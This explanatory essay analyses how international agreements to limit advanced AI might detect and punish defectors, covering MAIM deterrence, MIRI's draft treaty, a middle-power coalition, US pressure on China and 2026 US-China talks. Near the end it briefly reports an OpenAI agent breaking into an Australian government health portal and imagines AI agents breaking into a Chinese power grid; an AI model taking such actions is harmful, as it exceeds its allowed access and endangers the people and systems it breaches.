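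Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They would draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors without people, because it could produce a decisive lead very quickly. They accept that this line is blurry, but point out that Cold War deterrence worked without perfectly clear ones. They add that states could discuss what they would not tolerate.

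Automating research is a better red line than "superintelligence", but companies do it gradually. A rival would have to judge from outside how much of the work people still do, and would probably learn it from spies. Missiles were easier to monitor because the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's from space.

### Could a state hide its project?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. It adds that states could deliberately increase both visibility and the capacity for sabotage. Supporters of MAIM expect large AI projects to remain exposed, because they need enormous data centres and employ thousands of people, some of whom will leak information. Moving a project underground would take years, during which rivals could object or act.

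The threat of sabotage, however, gives states a reason to disperse and protect their projects, and to hide them, as the states Vipin Narang calls hiders did with their nuclear programs. Most of those states failed to get a bomb, but algorithms are easier to hide than uranium. Even if a state discovered a rival's dispersed project, it might not be able to disable all of it. Sabotage that only delays a project could make the rival angrier and more secretive, as the 2021 sabotage at Natanz did with Iran.

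### Could sabotage lead to nuclear war?

Supporters of MAIM hope that the milder responses will be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks. Only the threat of missiles would remain, and a state might not believe that its rival would start a war with a nuclear power over a computer project.

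Fearon doubts that AI would justify such a war. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. Destroying every missile at once is extremely complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would still have its deterrent. The first claim in the case for MAIM would then be too strong, and a state that was losing the race would have much less reason to attack.

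Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could still strike. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND research by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such attacks likely. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the answer depends on whether people "believe in powerful AI". This is a problem for MAIM, because leaders will threaten sabotage only if they believe in a decisive advantage, and that belief may lead them to go further than sabotage.

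Other researchers would rather make losing less dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival builds, without trying to slow anyone down. In the earlier example, if A's preparations kept its chance of winning at 65% instead of letting it fall to 30%, A would no longer want to attack. Such preparations would not reduce the danger that a developer loses control of its own AI.

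### Does a last resort strengthen sanctions?

A credible threat of force can make sanctions far more effective, because it reduces the chance that a violator finishes its weapon. In the earlier model of a permanent win, it would take a sanction of 61 points to deter a state with a 90% chance of escaping punishment. If an attack would stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, that chance falls to 45%, and a sanction of about 3.7 points is enough. The threat can also bring reluctant states into a coalition. Some European governments supported the 2012 oil embargo on Iran partly because they feared that Israel would otherwise attack.

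As with sanctions, though, the threat deters only if complying makes the punishment less likely. If a state thinks compliance would cut its risk of being bombed only from 60% to 40%, the weapon might protect it better. When Israel attacked Iran in 2025, Iran was not complying fully, but it was admitting inspectors and negotiating. Other governments are likely to remember that when they are asked to open their own sites to inspectors.

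The effect on agreements therefore depends on who controls the force and when they would use it. A threat to attack only after inspectors had confirmed a breach would give other states a reason to sign and to admit the inspectors. But if a rival might attack whenever it felt threatened, signing would reveal a state's targets without protecting it. MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, is closer to the second case because each state judges for itself, although they hope the danger will push states towards inspections.

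Even the first arrangement would be much less convincing against the United States or China than against Iran. Either could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so other states might well tolerate a violation rather than enforce the rule, and a government planning to cheat would expect this.

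## How would the proposed AI agreements deal with defectors?

The most detailed plans for restricting advanced AI come from researchers, not governments. They range from a trade club that shuns badly regulated countries to a treaty that would let its members bomb data centres. Each needs rules on who joins, what counts as a violation, who decides whether one has happened, what penalty follows and how a member can leave.

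### A club of certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, an early design published by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, proposed an international organisation that would check whether each country holds its AI developers to an agreed standard. It would certify countries, not companies. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling that country specialised chips.

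Under this proposal, a country that regulates laxly or leaves the club would lose its certificate and the market access that comes with it. Members would have their own reason to apply this penalty, because it would protect their companies from competitors that spend less on safety. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were credible for much the same reason.

The scheme would be hard to enforce, because customs officers would struggle to tell whether an uncertified country's AI had helped design a car or write its software. It also covers only civilian AI, so a government could run a military project without losing its certificate. Loss of market access might persuade a careless regulator to do better, but it would do little to deter a government that expected a decisive advantage.

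### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to control it. MIRI, an American organisation, considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods.

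An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect that these two countries could bring in nearly every other state, using sanctions where persuasion fails. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign.

The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
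|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility that inspectors could enter.

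Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner just below the size limit could break the main ban only very slowly. A large data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed could break it in under six hours by passing 10²⁴ operations.

Passing the limit is not the same as building a superintelligence. The same data centre would need more than three weeks to reach 100 times the limit, so others would have some time to respond. But that time shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient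 chips.

If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the draft assumes that it was trying to build superintelligence. This spares the other members a long argument about intentions, which reluctant governments could use as an excuse to do nothing. It also puts a company that carelessly exceeds the limits in the same legal category as a state seeking dominance.

### Could the accused block an inspection?

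Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours.

However, the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and nothing in the articles on the council, inspections or disputes excludes a member from voting on its own case. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping an inspection requires three-quarters of the council. The accused country can also reject individual inspectors, because it and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team.

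The same rule applies when the council decides whether a state has broken the treaty and how to respond. The United States and China could jointly punish Brazil, but neither could use the council to punish the other. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946.

The draft also gives the United States and China a different veto, which favours restraint. Inspectors from either country can refuse to approve any training run between the two thresholds, anywhere in the world. The United States could therefore stop a declared Chinese project, but it could not force its way into a hidden one, and a government that meant to cheat would presumably hide its project.

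Scher and colleagues propose other checks besides the council. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the treaty's technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both countries. Inspectors would have continuing access to declared data centres, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A veto would also look very suspicious. But the draft doesn't treat a veto as a violation, so a state could use one and remain in good standing.

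Even an honest process could take too long. A state that first asks for an explanation may have to wait five days. The council must then agree, and the accused has another 24 hours to open the site. Even if the council decided at once, the 100,000-chip data centre could exceed the limit about 25 times over in those six days.

A treaty could let inspections go ahead unless most members objected, or exclude the accused country from the vote. Either change would make the treaty formally stronger, but the United States or China might refuse to sign it. Scher and colleagues chose rules that fit what they call the "underlying geopolitical realities", and a council that could overrule either country would not fit them.

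### Sanctions and force

Once the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Protective Actions can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

The draft contains little on sanctions. It has no schedule of penalties, no commitment by members to impose them and no plan to compensate members that lose trade as a result. Each state would decide for itself whether to impose sanctions, so some could benefit from enforcement while leaving it to others, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

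The agreement covers force in far more detail. A member may use force, which the agreement calls a Protective Action, without the council's permission if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. Its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly say what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate for an attack that meets these conditions, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

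Between the United States and China, this comes close to mutual assured AI malfunction with written rules. The rules have some value, because a state that knows exactly what would end an attack has more reason to comply than Iran had in 2025. But the attacker judges the evidence, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq. The review also requires consensus, so an attacker on the council could veto any criticism of itself. And a nuclear power whose data centres were attacked might retaliate despite having promised not to.

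Scher and colleagues argue that states will take such actions whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state the conditions for them openly. That is a fair reason to include the article, but in giving it they also concede that their treaty would restrain a great power mainly through fear of attack.

### Leaving the MIRI treaty

When Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, it gave two years' notice and could then legally build what it liked. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent states from escaping its limits this way. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build a superintelligence, members can still attack it.

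A state that withdrew in order to race would have no reason to hand over its chips. The clause would mainly give the other states a warning that something was wrong and legal grounds to act before the year was over. That is more than the naval powers had, though it would not make acting any easier.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. Each great power could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. Chips could require a licence that several countries must keep renewing. Or states could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

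These options address a weakness of embargoes, which cannot remove the chips a violator already has. A shutdown switch would take effect in minutes and kill nobody. But it would also let Beijing cripple much of the American AI industry during a dispute over Taiwan, and let Washington do the same to China's. Both governments would therefore need extraordinary confidence that the other would use the switch only against a violation. Hackers would also have reason to target it.

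Scher and colleagues accept that letting chips remain in use shortens the breakout time. If governments instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would take away the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

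### A coalition without the superpowers

Countries such as Britain, India and Brazil have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and none of them could stop the race alone. They will most likely side with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence afterwards. A separate plan calls for these middle powers to instead form a coalition to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The plan assumes that neither country will help at the start.

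The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of world output but have less than 10% of the world's people, so these rich democracies alone would not qualify. Members would not have to impose sanctions on a superpower until the agreement took effect, which would give small states some protection while the coalition was weak.

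The plan would supplement an inspection system like MIRI's with red lines for AI research conducted outside that system, each with its own penalty. Members would begin with export controls on AI hardware and software and restrictions on buying AI services from outsiders, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence. Of the plans discussed here, this one relies most on full economic isolation.

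Members would impose each penalty together, so the target could not easily single out the one that moved first. Because the red lines would be published, a superpower would also know exactly what to avoid. But gradually escalating penalties give the target time to adapt at each step, as North Korea did.

The coalition is supposed to grow because each new member makes staying outside more damaging. Eventually, either superpower could isolate its rival by joining first, and the fear of being left out might push both towards the agreement. This is the coordination game that Barrett described for trade-backed treaties. The strategy works only if both superpowers think they have time, because a state that expected to finish a superintelligence within months would have little reason to worry about who might join a trade bloc next year.

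The plan's drafters largely accept this. They think that economic and diplomatic pressure could be enough if the coalition forms early, but that even full isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is near and will bring it total victory. The earlier model of a permanent win leads to the same conclusion.

Detecting defection would also be difficult, because the coalition would have no inspectors inside a superpower that refused to join. It would depend on satellites, leaks and whatever AI companies chose to announce, and many of its members get much of their intelligence from the United States. Setting the penalties in advance would avoid an argument over what they should be, but members would still have to agree that someone had done something to warrant them.

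### Could Washington pick off the members?

A superpower such as the United States could break up such a coalition by persuading only a few members to leave. Suppose the coalition has 20 members, needs 16 to hold, and gives each member 3 points if it does. The first four to leave would still enjoy the benefits, so each would accept almost any favour for going. The fifth would want more than 3 points, because its departure would end the coalition. The United States could therefore destroy benefits worth 60 points by offering favours worth little more than 3 in total.

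Penalties would increase the compensation needed to persuade states to leave. If each remaining member cut off trade worth 0.25 points with any state that left, the first state to leave would want at least 4.75 points and the fourth at least 4, for a total of about 20.5. The middle-power plan would apply its restrictions on outsiders to states that left, but at first these cover only AI products, so the actual total would probably be closer to the figure without penalties.

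In 2025 the United States threatened countries that supported the shipping charge, and it might threaten members of an AI agreement in the same way. It could also threaten to withdraw military protection, which several of the most likely members depend on.

Acting together would help only if members also shared the losses. A superpower could choose to retaliate against a single member, probably the one with the weakest government or the most exposed industry. The EU could not agree to insure Belgium against Russian retaliation, so a broader and poorer group that promised to share losses would need to set money aside before the first threat.

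### Using pressure to get a deal with China

The United States could also apply pressure on its own. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to control the pace of AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

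The first part of this argument is convincing. In Fearon's model, the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat, and Japan left the naval treaties, which gave it a smaller share than Britain or the United States. Some American supporters of pacing want a similarly lopsided deal. In his September essay, for example, Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

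A threat might still be useful if a country expects its rival to slow down anyway. Suppose China values an equal deal at 3 points, permanent second place at 1, and an open race at 2, because it might catch up. It would then sign an equal deal without any threat. But if it expected the United States to slow down regardless, racing alone might be worth 4 points, and the United States would have to threaten a penalty of more than 1 point to make the equal deal more attractive. A large enough penalty could also force China to accept second place, but China would then have a strong reason to break the deal once it had made itself less vulnerable.

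Some evidence suggests the threat is believable. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war as massive and effective, and Trump backed down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told NDTV that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. A government that wanted to slow its own AI industry would mind losing those components less, but it would still need rare earths for its missiles.

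Chips might be a better target for sanctions than trade in general, because the United States has an advantage in them. But it has already withheld the best chips, and China has shown little interest in the next best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Restrictions on renting chips abroad probably hurt China more, and the Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November.

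The threat must also be conditional, but the new restrictions were not. Bessent presented America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, not as something to bargain with. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. If Beijing thinks the restrictions will stay whatever it does, the restrictions give it no reason to slow down. Washington would have to say which ones it would lift in return for a deal, and persuade China that the next Congress would not put them back.

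### Does the United States need a deal?

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption behind such estimates that China would keep going at the same speed. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but says they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, adopt methods that others have already proved and sometimes obtain secrets, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

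ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies, and could probably do so without losing its lead. If so, holding back alone would be worth much more than 0 in the earlier table, and the race would not be a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Regulating alone would also require no sanctions, since there would be no agreement to break.

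The argument is strongest for a modest slowdown. It is hard to measure how much of China's progress depends on following the United States, and Chinese companies might become more inventive if they had to. A long American halt would also give them time to reach and pass the frontier, even if they moved slowly. A unilateral slowdown therefore cannot achieve MIRI's aim of preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

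A pacing deal also needs a definition of pacing. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. He warns that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later.

What inspectors can check depends on how an agreement defines pacing. ChinaTalk considers two versions. In one, companies limit the computing power they use or how far they let AI automate their research. In the other, they finish new models at the usual speed but wait longer before releasing them. A promise to wait is easy to verify because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. But the company could still use the model internally to build the next one, so ChinaTalk does not count waiting as pacing. Limits on computing power would slow development more directly, but both countries would have to open their data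 centres to inspectors. Limits on automated research would be even harder to check, because inspectors would need to know how much of the work people were doing.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Detection | Speed | Credibility of the penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified club | Reviews of each country's regulation; military AI left out | Slow, because each review takes time | Good, but the penalty is mild | Loss of market access |
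| MIRI draft | Strong at declared sites, but either great power can veto a search for hidden ones | Access within 24 hours, once the council agrees | Weak for sanctions; force is very risky against a nuclear power | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
| Middle-power plan | Weak inside a superpower that stays out | Fast, if all members follow the agreed steps | Depends on unity under American or Chinese pressure | The restrictions that outsiders face |
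| American throttling | Depends on what the deal limits | Fast, because Washington can act alone | China can retaliate, and may doubt that compliance would bring relief | Renewed throttling is the main deterrent |

Parts of these plans could be combined. The middle-power plan already takes its inspections from a treaty like MIRI's, and MIRI's draft could include the other plan's schedule of penalties. Even under a combined treaty, punishing the United States or China would still depend on the other's willingness to fight or to lose a great deal of trade.

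### What the two governments have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are discussing something much smaller than these proposals. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

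On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also described the incident channel but did not say whether it was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

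Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. An OpenAI agent had recently broken into an Australian government health portal.

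Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on television, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi also called for keeping AI under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them, as the Romanian news site Realitatea reported in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. These accounts describe the leaders' own conversation, so it is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue round due that month.

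These commitments don't limit how either country trains AI, so neither can yet defect by training a system that a ban would prohibit. The military understanding is a promise of restraint, but it has no text, inspectors or penalty. It would also be very hard to detect a general letting software decide when to attack.

If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick, detailed warning from Washington through the incident channel would still make Beijing less likely to mistake the break-in for an attack. The channel is useful for the accidents that Chayes and Chayes had in mind, where a government loses control of something without meaning to break a rule. It would not expose a government that was cheating on purpose, because that government would not report itself.

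Scher and colleagues would build up their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Their first steps include hotlines between American and Chinese officials, so the channel could be a start towards such a treaty. But Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results may already be close to the most the two countries can manage, since China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.
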